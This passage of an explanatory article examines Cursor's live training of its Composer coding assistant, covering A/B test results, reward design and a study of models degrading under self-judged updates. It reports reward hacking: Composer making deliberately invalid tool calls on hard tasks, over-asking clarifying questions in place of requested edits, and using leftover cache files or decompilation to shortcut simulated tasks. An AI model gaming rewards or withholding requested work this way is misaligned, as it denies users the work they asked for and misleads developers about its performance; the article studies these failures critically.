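### What the A/B test measured

Jackson and colleagues report three results from A/B testing of Composer 1.5.

| Measure | Change | Explanations other than better code |
|---|---|---|
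| The assistant's edit persists in the codebase | +2.28% | The assistant avoids risky edits, or users miss its errors |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% | Users give up without complaining |
| Latency | −10.3% | The assistant does less work per request |

Cursor doesn't give the number of users, the length of the test, the margins of error or the starting rates. It also doesn't define how long an edit has to survive to count. Suppose users complain in 10 per cent of conversations, and the reported change is relative. The rate would then fall to 9.69 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, a test would need about 140,000 independent conversations in each group. A popular coding tool can collect that many, so this small improvement may well be real.

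The measures are also not independent, since faster replies could reduce complaints even if the code were no better. Cursor probably used the same signals for both training and testing, as with OpenAI's thumbs ratings, so the results are weaker evidence that programmers got more done.

Composer's engineers treat simulation as the main source of the model's ability, and Dzhulgakov calls live training "the cherry on top". Cursor doesn't compare live training with the same effort spent on simulation, however. Composer 2 scored 61.3 per cent on CursorBench, against 44.2 for Composer 1.5, and the *Composer 2 Technical Report* attributes the gain to additional training on code and reinforcement learning in simulated sessions. That gain isn't directly comparable with a change in users' behaviour.

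### Two ways around the reward

Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, which are commands to do something such as read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because this let it avoid a bad reward.

Broken calls can become more common even though training never rewards them. Suppose that on very hard tasks the model makes proper attempts 95 per cent of the time and broken calls 5 per cent. The proper attempts usually fail, so training makes them less probable. If the ratio of proper attempts to broken calls falls from 19:1 to 1.9:1, broken calls rise to about a third of the total. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping broken calls in the training data as negative examples.

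Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not be penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor hasn't published Composer's reward, but the simplified one for Tab shows the incentive. An edit with a 20 per cent chance of acceptance receives an average reward of −0.05, which is worse than the 0 for showing nothing. Showing nothing is often the right choice for Tab, but a Composer user who has asked for a change gets a question instead.

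Some of these questions are useful, since programmers' requests are often vague. But Jackson and colleagues found that, because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask them never reversed. Without a fix, the share of responses with edits would have dropped steeply. They noticed this while monitoring the assistant and changed the reward to stabilise that share, but don't say how they changed it. By contrast, the versions of Meta AI trained on hearts asked too few questions.

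Avoiding risky edits can also make a success measure misleading. Suppose users make 100 requests, each leading to one edit. They keep 90 per cent of the edits from the 80 easy requests and 40 per cent from the 20 risky ones, for a total of 80 edits. If the assistant stops attempting the risky requests, the share of edits kept rises from 80 to 90 per cent, but users keep only 72 edits. A developer therefore has to track how often the assistant makes edits as well as how often users keep them.

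### Whether users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues think live training carries a greater risk of reward hacking but makes the hacking harder to hide. In simulation, cheating just produces a higher score, whereas real users want their work done, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report". They correctly note that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition, but both of Composer's hacks arose because the reward did not capture this.

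Users' reactions also don't seem to have been enough to expose the hacks. Cursor found the excessive questions through monitoring, and the rule for discarding examples kept the broken calls out of training. Cursor's automated monitoring tools have also caught hacks in simulation, and *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes two. In one task, the model had to rebuild a feature deleted from a program, and it recovered part of the deleted code from a leftover cache file. In another, it decompiled a program to reconstruct missing information.

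The argument is strongest when code fails visibly. If a program won't start, the user soon complains or removes the edit, and Composer usually gets feedback within an hour. But a security flaw can stay in the codebase for months, and the edit that introduced it would count as a success if success were measured by whether edits persist.

Signals from programmers can mislead even when the code has no hidden faults. GitHub originally optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, this could favour many short, simple suggestions, so the company began to count how many accepted characters stayed in the code. A company has no equivalent check when someone asks its chatbot about a medical symptom.

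### When repeated updates make a model worse

A model that keeps training on its own work can build on earlier mistakes, even though a single poor reward may do little damage. *Learning through Discernment* tests this with Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. Each model worked on 30 tasks a day and trained overnight on the attempts a judge had accepted. The study covers 127 runs, all with simulated users and some lasting a simulated year.

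In a simulated online shop, the smaller model initially scored 13 out of 100. When the judge had access to the true outcome, the score rose to about 62 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own work after reading the user's reaction, the score peaked at 52 around day 6, fell to 15 by day 14 and ended the year at 5.

The study also used a separate, fixed model to classify users' reactions. One version counted messages in which users politely gave up, such as "thanks for trying", as approval. Three of its five runs collapsed after the first night, when they had trained on one to three such messages. A stricter version accepted only clear verdicts on the result. Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the runs that used true outcomes. By day 60 they had dropped to between 9 and 22, although at most a tenth of their training examples were failures.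 The cause of the decline is unknown. The stricter version accepted about two examples a day, compared with about 20 for the judge that had access to the true outcomes.

Results were worse when users couldn't see whether the assistant had succeeded. In a customer-service test, simulated customers thanked the assistant but couldn't check the company's database. The judge read their thanks correctly, but 80 per cent of the conversations it accepted were failures. Over 30 days, the larger model's success rate fell from 23 to 4 per cent. Training only on true successes also lowered it, to 13 per cent. Most of those successes came from airline tasks, and the model got worse at telephone support, which it never practised. With only three runs per method, the gap between 4 and 13 per cent could be due to chance.

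These results don't predict what would happen to Composer. Composer 2 has about a trillion parameters, and Cursor trains on much larger batches that include negative examples. The shopping task was also simple. The model mostly learned to complete a purchase, and when it collapsed, it stopped buying. Cursor's tests would almost certainly catch such a collapse before release.

A gradual decline is harder to catch. Suppose each update makes a model 0.1 per cent worse at something, too little for a test to detect. With one update every five hours, the model would go through 144 updates in 30 days and end up about 13 per cent worse. A developer can guard against this by also comparing new versions with a fixed older one.

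### After Composer 1.5

Cursor was still using live training after it released Composer 2 in March 2026. Cassano said the company was trying to shorten the interval between updates while it worked out the right settings, but would later have to lengthen it as the assistant took on longer tasks. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on such tasks to be rarer but clearer, because users will judge a finished result. It will also be harder to tell which of hundreds of steps caused a failure.

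For Composer 2.5, Cursor addressed that problem with a technique similar to SDPO that uses hints Cursor constructs instead of users' messages. The training system inserts a hint, such as a list of the available tools, where the model made a mistake and updates the model for that step only. Cursor credits the new model's gains to this technique, harder simulated tasks and more training, and doesn't mention live updates.

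The same is true of the larger models that Cursor has since trained with SpaceXAI. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* describes training on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including programmers' interactions with AI agents, followed by reinforcement learning in constructed environments. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes a longer run on problems that take many hours. SpaceX completed its acquisition of Cursor in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026), and the product became Grok Build in November, according to *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026). These sources don't establish whether the five-hour loop is still running.

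Other companies use parts of this approach. Cognition, which makes the coding tool Windsurf, reports that it changes its training runs directly in response to feedback from real users. Among the chatbots discussed earlier, the closest examples are GPT-5's router, which doesn't write the answers, and Meta's characters, which were never trained with users' reactions as direct rewards.

A five-hour update cycle would be riskier for a general chatbot than for a coding assistant. Bad advice may take weeks to cause visible harm, and by then the model could have been updated a hundred times. The schedule would also leave little time for the kind of manual testing that gave OpenAI a hint of GPT-4o's flattery.
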